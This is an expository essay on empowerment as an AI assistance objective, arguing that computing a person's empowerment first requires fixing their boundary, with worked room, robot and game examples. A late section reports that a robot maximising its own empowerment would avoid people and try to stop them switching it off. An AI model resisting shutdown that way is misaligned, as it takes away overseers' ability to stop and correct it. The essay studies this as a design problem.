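# Why computing another agent's empowerment presupposes knowing where that agent's boundary lies

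## What empowerment measures and what a boundary is

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent can affect what it will later sense. It was introduced in *Empowerment* (2005) by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who wanted one measure to cover a bacterium surrounded by sugar, a chimpanzee with high rank and a person with money in the bank. They argued that all three are well placed because they have more options. They meant the measure to motivate an agent's own behaviour when it has no pressing task.

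Some AI safety researchers have since proposed that an AI system should preserve or raise the empowerment of the people around it. Such a system, the assistant, has to compute another person's empowerment, and the formula starts from a list of the variables through which that person acts and those through which the person senses. The question is whether a method built on empowerment can avoid specifying that list first. Stating the question properly requires two concepts, empowerment and the boundary of an agent.

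### The perception-action loop

A later introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), describes the world at each discrete time step with four variables. The actuator A is whatever the agent acts through, such as muscles or motors, and the sensor S is whatever it senses with. M is the agent's memory, and R is the rest of the world. A single variable can represent many limbs or many sense organs.

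At each step of the loop, the state of R produces a sensor reading S, and the agent picks an action A based on S and M. That action and the current state of R together produce the next state of R, which produces the next sensor reading. In the 2005 model, R also includes the agent's own body, to the extent that the body carries the effects of actions back to the sensors.

Empowerment asks how much information the choice of A could carry to a later S. The mutual information between them is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the sensor reading and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. This depends on how often the agent picks each action, since an agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing. To remove the dependence, one tries every probability distribution p(a) over actions and keeps the largest result:

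E = max over p(a) of I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊₁)

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It is the most information that the choice of an input can carry to an output. Here the input is the actuator and the output is the sensor. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment. An agent that can reliably produce either of two distinguishable readings has one bit. If an agent has two buttons and two lights, and the wrong light comes on one time in ten, it has about 0.53 bits.

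The probabilities in the formula have to describe what actions cause. People who carry umbrellas in the morning often have wet shoes by evening, but the umbrellas don't cause the wet shoes. Computing empowerment therefore means setting A by intervention. One disconnects the actuator from everything that normally drives it, chooses its value independently, and observes the sensor. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that remains. Records of ordinary behaviour can sometimes replace the experiment, but Salge and colleagues point out that this works only where one can rule out a common cause of A and S and any influence of S on A.

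Empowerment counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensor, even if an outside observer might see more. Klyubin and colleagues discuss turning the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feel of the hands counts too. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a certain neuron fire. If you never perceive any effect of its firing, that control adds nothing to your empowerment. Recent work often replaces the sensor with the future state of the world, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does. The substitution makes little difference in that paper's model, where the human observes the whole state, but it can change the measured empowerment of an agent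 that sees only part of the world.

### Horizons and reachable states

A single action often shows too little of an agent's situation, so the usual version takes a sequence of n actions and reads the sensor after the last one:

E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The number n is the horizon. In the standard form, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without adjusting to what happens along the way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a less restrictive form, in which each action may respond to what has happened so far.

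In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). H(S) is greatest when every reachable sensor state is equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach.

A second paper from 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, supplies the standard example. An agent on an endless square grid senses its own position and at each step can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, and in n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1. Five steps give it 61 reachable cells and 5.93 bits of empowerment. There are 3,125 different five-step sequences, but they lead to only those 61 cells, and each cell counts once however many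 sequences end there.

If the grid also contains a box that the agent can push, and the sensor reports the box's position, five-step empowerment near the box reaches up to 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If the sensor omits the box's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as without a box. The physics and available actions are identical in both cases, and only the choice of variables in S differs.

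Empowerment also depends on the horizon. With five steps, empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells), so it distinguishes dead ends from junctions. With one step, it reflects only the adjacent walls. Salge and colleagues observe that with a hundred steps the agent could get from any cell to any other, so empowerment would be log₂ 100 everywhere. A sensor that recorded every past action would also make empowerment equal everywhere, because every action sequence would then count as a distinct outcome. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because no place looks better than another to an agent that can do and sense everything.

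The simple count fails when there is noise, and finding the best distribution over actions then takes an iterative procedure, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Not knowing the circumstances also lowers the value. Suppose two buttons control two lights and somebody swaps the wiring at random each morning. Averaged over both wirings, pressing a button gives no information about which light turns on, so the value is zero. It is one bit if computed separately for each wiring. Most applications compute it separately for each state r of the world, as E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r).

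Empowerment scores an agent's state and does not predict the agent's behaviour. An agent on the open grid has 5.93 bits at a horizon of five whether it moves or stays still. Salge and colleagues stress that even an agent that seeks empowerment does not act according to the maximising distribution. It compares the empowerment of different places and moves towards the one with more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the maximising policy as "a device for scoring the state".

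*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between having control and exercising it. A hiker who climbs to the summit and stays there has high potential empowerment, the quantity defined above, because many trails are open. The hiker exercises that control by walking down one trail or another. In the paper's terms, effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of behaving actually transmits, and it involves no maximisation. The two are easy to confuse, and some methods for training assistants use effective empowerment.

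### Boundaries and Markov blankets

An agent's boundary, as used here, divides the world's variables into those that belong to the agent and those that do not, and it includes the sensors and actuators that connect the two sides. The best-known attempt to define this boundary precisely is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for probabilistic networks. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later built it into the free energy principle, his theory of how living things maintain themselves.

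A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Write μ for the internal variables, η for the external ones and b for the blanket. As Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, set it out, the condition is

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

or equivalently p(μ | b, η) = p(μ | b). Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

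The condition allows inside and outside to be correlated. Da Costa and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian variables, one external, one blanket and one internal. Their numbers give a correlation of one third between the external and internal variables. If the blanket variable is held fixed, the correlation is zero, because the two are linked only through the blanket.

The blanket has two parts, sensory and active, so together with the internal and external variables there are four kinds of variable. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines them by which direct influences are missing. In a living cell, for example, the membrane can be treated as the blanket.

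| Variables | In a cell | No direct influence from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | the chemistry inside the membrane | external variables |
| Sensory | receptors on the surface | internal variables |
| Active | filaments that push and pull the membrane | external variables |
| External | the surrounding fluid | internal variables |

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) says that for an animal's nervous system, the active variables are the states of its actuators and the sensory variables are the states of its sense organs. These look like the A and S of empowerment, though whether empowerment needs the whole blanket or only those two parts is a separate question.

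Pearl's blanket is a fact about probabilities, whereas Friston's also restricts what may influence what, and critics complain that the literature conflates the two. A visible edge also need not be a blanket of either kind. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical reaction that forms cell-like spots, which grow, divide and die. Pearson first took the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket. Knowing the flow raised the dependence between inside and outside from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), whereas knowing a true blanket would have removed it. This is probably because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so fixing it ties the two together. Knowing the concentrations at the edge itself lowered the dependence by only about a fifth. A band of surroundings about as thick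 as the spot's radius did separate the inside from the rest, so by this test the visible edge was the wrong place to draw the boundary.

Empowerment relates an agent's action now to its sensor reading later, so computing it also requires a persistence condition, a rule for deciding whether something at the later time is still the same agent. For a cell, Kirchhoff and colleagues tie this condition to the Markov blanket, arguing that the cell ceases to exist when its blanket deteriorates.

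### Why compute someone else's empowerment

The usual plan for a helpful machine is to work out what a person wants and then help them get it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) notes that the first step is hard because people pursue their goals poorly, do not know their goals, or change their minds. Programmers face a mild form of this problem every day. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that suggests a large block of code, which the user accepts and then spends time fixing because one part relies on a wrong guess.

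Empowerment seems to let an assistant help a person without knowing their goals, because its formula contains no goal. For example, the assistant can unlock doors without asking which one the person wants to go through. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure of power with the same aim, based on the goals that people might have. This measure does not require knowing anyone's actual goal, but it does require a model of how people would behave given each possible goal.

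Researchers have only partly settled how far having more options helps an agent. Ji and colleagues proved that in worlds with finitely many states, and with tasks drawn evenly from all directions, a state's potential empowerment guarantees a minimum gain from adapting to a task not yet known. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and almost no such gain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a related weakness, which is that an assistant that maximises empowerment may prefer to give a person great influence over things that matter to none of their goals. For example, control of a wall display with a thousand patterns adds about ten bits of empowerment, while control of a front door that opens and shuts adds only one.

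So the assistant can work without knowing the person's goals, though it loses some relevance, but it needs to know more about the person. Salge and colleagues say that AI systems without a robot body need "a clear interface between an agent and the world" before anyone can compute their empowerment. A robot that computes its own empowerment has this interface in its wiring, where a designer has already marked the motors and cameras. An assistant observing a person in a room has to get the person's A and S from somewhere else.

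## The argument, tested on one room with four boundaries

The claim that an assistant must settle a person's boundary before computing that person's empowerment rests on four premises.

1. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel. To compute it, one has to specify the channel's inputs and their possible values, its outputs and how finely they register differences, and the horizon.
2. The result is a particular agent's empowerment only if the inputs are that agent's actuators and the outputs are that agent's sensors.
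3. Two reasonable specifications can rank the same two options in opposite orders.
4. Maximising empowerment does not pick out the right specification.
5. Therefore an assistant that ranks its options by a person's empowerment depends on a decision about that person's boundary, and the decision has to come from outside the empowerment calculation.

A stronger version of the argument adds that the boundary must be a Markov blanket.

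Premise 1 follows from the definition. It lies behind the call by Salge and colleagues for a clear interface between agent and world, which for an AI system without a robot body means "some kind of substitute for embodiment". Newer definitions have the same requirement. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from what they call an interface, a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. Only then do they define an agent, as a rule that turns a history of such signals into the next action. Their version of empowerment is

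E = max over λ in Λ of I(A from step a to b → O from step c to d)

Here λ is one way of behaving and Λ is the set of ways available to the agent. The arrow stands for directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later observations and so allows the agent to react along the way. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) adopts this definition and likewise takes the two time windows as given. The definition is more flexible than the original, and the user must specify more to apply it.

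The same work gives a reason to take premise 2 seriously. Abel, Bowling and colleagues note that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. They also define plasticity as how much an agent's observations can influence its actions, and prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. They speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its empowerment and plasticity are both above zero. By their theorem, a room would then count as an agent whenever the person in it does. Given two streams of signals, we can't tell from the mathematics which one comes from the person.

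### Two plans for one room

A world that Capdepuy (2010) analysed in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* illustrates premise 3. It has three cells in a row, and an agent that senses its position and can step left, step right or stay. From the middle cell the agent can reach all three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. At either end a wall blocks one of the steps, so the agent can reach only two cells and its empowerment is 1 bit.

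Now put a person in the middle cell and add a door on each side, three lamps and a phone. All the lamps start off, and a lamp with no connection to the phone stays off. In one time step the person can move one cell and also use the phone to set every connected lamp. Nothing is noisy, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor readings. A robot has two plans:

- **Plan X:** lock both doors and connect all three lamps to the phone.
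- **Plan Y:** open both doors and connect one lamp.

Suppose first that the robot draws the boundary at the person's body, with the legs as actuators and position as the only sensor reading. The person can reach one position under X, which gives 0 bits, and three under Y, which gives 1.58 bits, so the robot opens the doors. A designer might choose this sensor deliberately. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that restricting the calculation to location sensors makes empowerment a measure of influence over one's future location.

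The phone could also count as part of the person. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) argues that technology can move an agent's boundary, and asks where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman works with specialised tools. The physicist Niels Bohr raised the same problem with a person holding a stick, which may be part of how the person acts and observes, depending on the activity. If the phone is included and the sensor reading covers position and lamps, X allows one position and eight lamp patterns, or 3 bits. Y allows three positions and two lamp patterns, which makes six combinations, or 2.58 bits. X now gives the person more empowerment, so the robot chooses it and locks the person in.

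A narrower boundary encloses only the nervous system and leaves the legs outside. Its actuators are the nerve signals to the legs, and its sensors are the nerves that report leg movement. If the person can make the stepping movement even against a locked door, they can produce three distinguishable feelings under either plan. Both plans then score 1.58 bits, so the robot has no reason to prefer open doors to locked ones.

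The last boundary encloses the person and the robot together, so the choice between X and Y becomes one of this larger agent's own actions. X leads to eight outcomes and Y to six, but two outcomes are common to both (the person in the middle cell, with only the first lamp on or with every lamp off). That leaves 12 distinct outcomes, or 3.58 bits. The robot can no longer rank its plans, because this single number covers both. Ranking them would require holding the robot's choice fixed and computing each case separately, which puts the robot outside the boundary again.

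| Boundary | Sensor reading | Plan X | Plan Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | position | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | Y |
| Body and phone | position and lamps | 3 bits | 2.58 bits | X |
| Nervous system | felt leg movement | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | tie |
| Person and robot | position and lamps | 3.58 bits for both plans together | (same) | no ranking |

In this room, giving the person more senses makes the problem worse instead of favouring the open doors. Suppose the person senses position, lamps and leg movement. Under X there are three felt movements and eight lamp patterns, which makes 24 readings, or 4.58 bits. Under Y the felt movement already reveals the position, so there are still only six readings, or 2.58 bits. The locked room now scores two bits higher, because the person can feel three different steps whether or not any of them changes their position.

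The reversal depends on the numbers. If X connected only two lamps, X would score 2 bits with the boundary around body and phone, and Y would score higher there too. Premise 3 is only that a reversal can happen. The room example establishes that, but not how often reversals happen in practice.

Other quantities computed for agents also depend on the boundary. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) showed this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Programmers can treat a step that processes the program's input as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that choice changes the value functions, which estimate future reward. Jiang then found an analysis of one standard algorithm whose guarantees hold wherever the boundary lies. This solution does not apply to the room, because moving the person's boundary changes the quantity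 that the robot maximises, whereas Jiang's alternatives are equivalent descriptions of one problem.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on prior commitments, including a boundary, which they call arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. The room example supports their claim of dependence on a boundary, but not their claim that the choice of boundary is arbitrary. Someone who thinks that locking a person in is a poor way to help has a good reason to reject the boundary that leads to that recommendation. But that reason is a judgement about what matters to people, the kind that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

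### Why maximising empowerment cannot choose the boundary

With one exception, described below, adding a variable to the sensors or the actuators never lowers the capacity. An assistant therefore can't avoid the decision by computing empowerment for every candidate boundary and keeping the one with the highest value.

Take the sensors first. Let S be the existing sensor and S′ the new one. For any distribution over actions,

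I(A; S, S′) = I(A; S) + I(A; S′ | S) ≥ I(A; S)

The extra term is the information the new sensor adds about the action, given the old reading, and it cannot be negative. The inequality holds for every distribution over actions, so it also holds for the maximum.

For an extra actuator A′ the same rule gives

I(A, A′; S) = I(A; S) + I(A′; S | A) ≥ I(A; S)

The larger agent can choose A′ with the same probabilities A′ had when it was part of the world. Its capacity is therefore at least as high as the old one, and choosing A′ differently may raise it.

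Both results are cases of a general principle from Claude Shannon. Zhang and Tepedelenlioğlu (2013), in *Analytical and Numerical Characterizations of Shannon Ordering for Discrete Memoryless Channels*, explain that one channel includes another if an engineer can simulate the second by processing the inputs and outputs of the first. The first channel then has at least as much capacity as the second. Ignoring a sensor is one way to process outputs, and leaving an actuator at a fixed setting is one way to process inputs. The two channels need not have the same sets of inputs and outputs (*A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels*, 2017), so the principle applies when comparing a body with a body plus a phone.

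It does not order every pair of channels. For example, moving the boundary from the nervous system to the body lowers the value of plan X from 1.58 bits to 0. This change replaces felt movement with position, so it is not a pure addition.

The exception concerns actuators that normally respond to something unknown. In the earlier example, somebody swaps the wiring between two buttons and two lights at random each morning. If a phone detects the swap and corrects for it, each button always works the same light, and the person has one bit of empowerment with the phone outside the boundary. If the phone's correction setting is instead counted among the person's actuators, computing empowerment means setting it independently of everything else, including the wiring. The correction is then right only half the time, and the capacity drops to zero.

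As before, computing empowerment separately for each state of the wiring restores the lost bit. Counting "leave the phone alone" as one of the available settings also restores it. The second remedy is safer over several steps, because the phone may respond to chance events that nobody could know about at the start.

Under that condition, an assistant that picked the boundary by maximising empowerment would keep enlarging it. It would add the phone and the lamps to the person, then itself, then the rest of the building, and nothing in the calculation would stop it.

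Researchers met this problem when they used empowerment to design sensors. Klyubin and colleagues ran a simulated evolution in which an agent's sensors changed so as to increase its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. Salge and colleagues say that the penalty was there "to avoid degeneracy". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* reports that, with such a penalty, some sensors reliably disappeared while others provided enough empowerment to outweigh it. In animals, the metabolic energy that a sense uses acts as the penalty. Capdepuy cites an estimate that a fly spends about a tenth of its metabolic energy on its eyes, and gives the blind cave fish as a species that stopped spending energy on a sense it could not use.

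A penalty for including more in the person stops the boundary from growing, but someone has to invent the size of the penalty, and whoever does so in effect chooses the boundary. Suppose that including the phone and lamps incurs a penalty of c bits, and that the robot uses whichever of the first two boundaries scores higher under each plan. Before the penalty, including them adds 3 bits under X but only 1 bit under Y. If c is between 1 and 3, the phone is part of the person under X but not under Y, so the person's extent depends on what the robot does. The robot locks the doors if c is below about 1.42 and opens them if c is higher.

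### Whether the boundary has to be a Markov blanket

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa hold that the boundary of any object of study must, mathematically, be a Markov blanket, and they use the two terms interchangeably. Applied to empowerment, their claim would mean that an assistant has to find a person's Markov blanket before it can compute that person's empowerment.

In this room, empowerment can be computed even when the listed variables are not a blanket. With the boundary at the body, the only listed actuators are the legs and the only sensor reading is position. But the person's thumb still controls the lamps through the phone, and lamplight still reaches the person's eyes. Knowing the leg movement and the position therefore does not make the person's brain independent of the lamps, as a blanket would require. The values of 0 and 1.58 bits are still well defined because the calculation uses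 only the probability of each sensor reading given each action, and those probabilities exist even when influence also passes by other routes.

If the outside interferes with the sensor itself, the capacity drops but is still defined, as with the buttons that sometimes lit the wrong light. Leaks cause more trouble for an assistant that works from records of behaviour, because a hidden common cause can mislead it.

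A defender of blankets could answer that being well defined is a low standard. One can compute the capacity from any doorknob to any thermometer, and the result is nobody's empowerment. That is correct, and it is the reason for premise 2. It still does not follow that the boundary has to be an exact blanket. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an essay on how to define living systems for AI safety, asks only for an approximate one and measures how much it leaks. Write V for the inside of the system, A and P for the active and passive parts of its boundary, and E for the environment. The essay defines infiltration as

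I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

which it then combines over time, for example by averaging. This is the information that the environment has about the next state of the inside and the active boundary, beyond what the system's own present state already reveals. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the outward direction. A perfect boundary has zero for both, and the essay allows for real organisms that fall short.

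Exact blankets may also be rare in living things. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard physical models to argue that blankets are hard to obtain in systems away from equilibrium, which include all organisms. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) objects that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, and concludes that stable blankets are not a feature of organisms. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that many such criticisms apply only to static blankets, and that a blanket can move with its object. Even if this reply succeeds in showing that some organisms have blankets, it does not show that computing empowerment requires one.

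So a blanket is not necessary. To test whether one would be sufficient, suppose the robot has found a perfect blanket around the person and the phone, with position and lamps on the sensory side. The earlier calculation for this boundary gave 3 bits for X and 2.58 bits for Y. Any one of three further decisions can reverse that ranking without moving the blanket.

- **The range of actions.** Suppose that the person has never once used the third lamp. If the robot counts only the settings it has seen, X offers four lamp patterns, or 2 bits, and Y wins. The blanket condition concerns which variables are independent of which. It does not supply the list of things the person could do.
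- **The resolution.** Suppose that the person notices how many lamps are on but not which ones. X then offers four readings, from none to three, and again scores 2 bits. Y still has six readings.
- **The horizon.** Suppose that the phone can switch only one lamp per time step. After one step X offers four patterns and loses to Y. After two steps it offers seven, or 2.81 bits, and wins. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, that short-term and long-term empowerment usually lead to different actions.

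Finding the blanket also requires first deciding what counts as internal. In *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues drew a network of variables, labelled one as internal and traced the blanket around it. When they labelled a different variable as internal, they got a different blanket. They conclude that a blanket does not define inside and outside, because one can identify it only after making that choice. Algorithms that search data for blankets have to make the choice too. Bruineberg and colleagues also criticise a well-known simulation by Friston, in which drifting particles clump together and some of them form a blanket around the rest. The particles affected one another through both mechanical and electrochemical forces, but Friston used only the electrochemical ones to find the blanket and did not explain why he left out the mechanical ones.

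According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), a Markov blanket of Friston's kind settles an object's identity only in space, while the particles that make up the blanket change from one moment to the next. A blanket therefore also fails to supply the persistence condition, which matters most when the person could die or be replaced before the sensor reading.

The test supports only a weaker claim. Computing an agent's empowerment requires specifying its interface, which consists of its actuators with their possible settings and its sensors with their resolution. It also requires specifying a horizon and, if the agent might change or end within it, a persistence condition. It does not require sorting every other variable into inside or outside the agent.

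One can treat the phone as an external tool, with the person's thumb as the actuator, or as part of the person, with the phone's radio signal as the actuator. As long as the thumb can produce every signal, X scores 3 bits and Y scores 2.58 on either view. If the robot takes the phone away, the same person has lost some options on the first view, while on the second the robot has removed part of the agent.

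### Three senses of "prior"

People who say that the boundary is "prior" to empowerment may mean that it comes first in the definition, that engineers have to find it first, or that the assistant has to be certain of it first. The argument supports these claims to different degrees.

The argument is correct as a claim about the definition of empowerment. The formula contains A and S, and nobody can compute it until someone specifies what they stand for. If an assistant computes a person's empowerment, some part of its program treats certain variables as that person's actions and others as what the person senses, even if the assistant never represents a boundary explicitly.

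The claim about engineering is much weaker. A designer can stipulate the interface without building a boundary detector. The interface can also result from empowerment calculations. In the sensor-evolution experiments, the program proposed a set of sensors, computed the agent's empowerment with them, subtracted a penalty for the sensors and tried another set, so it reached the final interface only after many calculations. Each calculation still started from a candidate interface, as the definition requires. An assistant could in principle refine its estimates of a person's boundary and empowerment together, provided that the choice of boundary also depends on something other than empowerment.

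The robot does not need to be certain where the boundary lies either. Capdepuy notes that empowerment has an exact value for an outside observer who knows the true probabilities, while an agent working from its own experience has only estimates. An assistant can likewise work from an estimate of the boundary. Suppose the robot gives probability q to the boundary around body and phone and the remaining probability to the body alone. The expected score is 3q bits for X and 1.58 + q bits for Y, so the robot should lock the doors only if q is above about 0.79. This assumes that a bit at one boundary is worth as much as a bit at the other, which somebody must judge separately.

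Sometimes the robot doesn't need even rough probabilities. If it could open both doors and connect all three lamps, that plan would score 1.58 bits for the body, 4.58 for the body and phone, and 1.58 for the nervous system. The plan does at least as well as X and Y at each of these boundaries, so the robot could choose it without deciding which boundary is right. Neither averaging nor comparing scores works for the boundary around person and robot, because that boundary doesn't give each plan a separate score. A robot that is unsure where the person ends can still act sensibly, but it has to treat its own choice of plan as outside the person.

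## A robot that protects a person by keeping their empowerment high

A robot can treat itself as outside a person's boundary and choose actions that keep that person's empowerment high. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed this as part of a substitute for the laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence. When two laws conflict, the earlier one takes priority.

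Salge and Polani object that these laws rely on language. To follow them, a robot has to understand any order that anyone might give, as well as the word "harm", whose meaning people still dispute in court. They also doubt the usual engineering solution, a switch that stops the robot, because safety sometimes requires the robot to act. *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans* (The Conversation, 2017), a popular article from the same research group, gives the example of a care robot that has to catch an old person who falls.

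Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the proposal a "language-free stand-in" for Asimov's laws. Salge and Polani meant it to guide a robot alongside its main task, not to be a complete ethics for robots. Other researchers later trained assistants on the same idea.

### One formula and three pairs of variables

The proposal puts two agents into the perception-action loop. The robot has a sensor S and an actuator A, the human has a sensor Sʰ and an actuator Aʰ, and they share the surrounding world R. At each step both agents sense R and act, and their actions and the current state of R produce its next state. Salge and Polani measure three channels through this loop.

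| Quantity | Actuator | Sensor | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | human's, Aʰ | human's, Sʰ | First Law (protect people) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | human's, Aʰ | robot's, S | Second Law (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | robot's, A | robot's, S | Third Law (protect itself) |

The robot chooses its actions to raise all three. When it computes the human's empowerment, it counts itself as part of R, and when it computes its own, it counts the human as part of R. The formula is the same each time, so protection, obedience and self-preservation differ only in which variables the designer assigns to which agent. Salge and Polani note that if the human and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be identical. Simulations often give every agent a full view of the world, so the designer has to restrict the sensors for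 the two quantities to differ.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses different variables. It measures transfer empowerment from one agent's action to another agent's later action, so it counts only influence on the other agent's decisions. If a person shoves a robot aside without changing its decisions, the shove counts in Salge and Polani's version but not in this one.

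### The laser and the safety switch

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not hurt the robot, which can interrupt the beam with its body. They computed the person's empowerment for every position the robot could take. Empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam near the right-hand wall, because the person could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood right beside the person and got in the way. When the robot was farther away, its exact position made no difference. The robot therefore has a reason to block the laser without any rule about lasers, but only when the person is close enough to the barrier to cross it.

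Salge and Polani chose movement as the person's actuator in this simulation and the person's own position as the sensor. With the same choice in the three-cell room, the robot opened the doors. They say that the sensors a designer gives the human determine which of the human's abilities the robot will protect, and that an agent with position sensors "will only care about mobility". Leaving the lights on would not raise the empowerment such a robot computes for a person who could walk just as far in the dark.

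The only physical robot Salge and Polani discuss comes from earlier work. It followed a person through a room with obstacles while trying to maintain its own empowerment, so it avoided walls and a narrow passage. Its programmers hard-coded it to follow the person and left the person's behaviour out of the model. Salge and Polani then simulated a simplified version in which a safety switch turns the robot off within a fixed distance of the person. To compute the robot's empowerment, they needed a prediction of where the person would go, but no sensors for the person. They used 2,000 random paths over the next three steps and compared a vague prediction with a more accurate one. The robot's empowerment fell to zero inside the switch-off zone. The more accurate prediction moved the zone and sharpened the contrast between good and bad positions.

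An agent can have more empowerment if it can predict what a person will do. In the open grid, an agent can reach five cells in one step, which gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment. Suppose a person has an even chance of coming close enough to switch it off before it moves. Its empowerment is then exactly 1 bit. If it could foresee each time whether the person would come, it would average 1.16 bits.

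A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore tend to avoid people, especially unpredictable ones. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), say that a robot which maintains its empowerment would also try to stop anyone from shutting it down.

Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay within the person's reach. Salge and Polani treated the person's movement as the actuator and the robot's position as the sensor, and found that transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around the person at the switch-off distance. There the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it continue by stepping away. On the grid, someone who can decide whether the robot makes its next move has one bit of transfer empowerment. The ring lies where the robot's own empowerment begins to fall, because the person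 gains control over the robot's position as the robot loses it. How strongly the robot resists being switched off depends on how the designer weights its own empowerment against transfer empowerment.

In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person clearly, which makes transfer empowerment high in those positions. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to direct such a robot with gestures, though they accept that this is far from following spoken orders. But any consistent response raises the measure. In open space, a robot that stepped left whenever the person stepped right would score as well as one that copied the step.

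### A companion in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already tried a similar combination in a computer game. They built a companion for the player of a simple dungeon game, in which the player, the companion and their enemies take turns to move one step, shoot or do nothing. The companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

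0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment here runs from the companion's actions to the player's sensor, the opposite direction from Salge and Polani's version. The designers found the weights by experiment and usually set the horizon to two of each character's own moves.

The designers also specified the player's actuator, which covers moving, shooting and idling, and the player's sensor, which reports the player's position, direction and health, and whether the game is running, won or lost. The companion never has to work out which character is the player or what the player can do, because the designers built both into the game.

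With this information, the companion behaved well in several staged situations. It shot an enemy who was about to kill the player. It followed the player through a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if it had considered only its own empowerment. When enemies threatened both of them, it first escaped, letting the player take a wound, and then shot the player's attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead. The evidence consists of the designers' descriptions of these scenes. The designers had not yet studied how people experienced playing with the companion.

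Two of the behaviours needed changes to the companion's model. At first the companion protected the player only if it looked far enough ahead to foresee the player's death. A wounded character in this game acts as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero, so a wound takes away no options. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. At half health, an action works half the time and otherwise has no effect. The companion then prevented wounds as well as deaths.

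They argue that injury does reduce what living things can do, which makes the fix reasonable. The companion responds to wounds at this short horizon because its designers wrote in a link between injury and ability. Pain that left a person fully able to act would still not lower the score.

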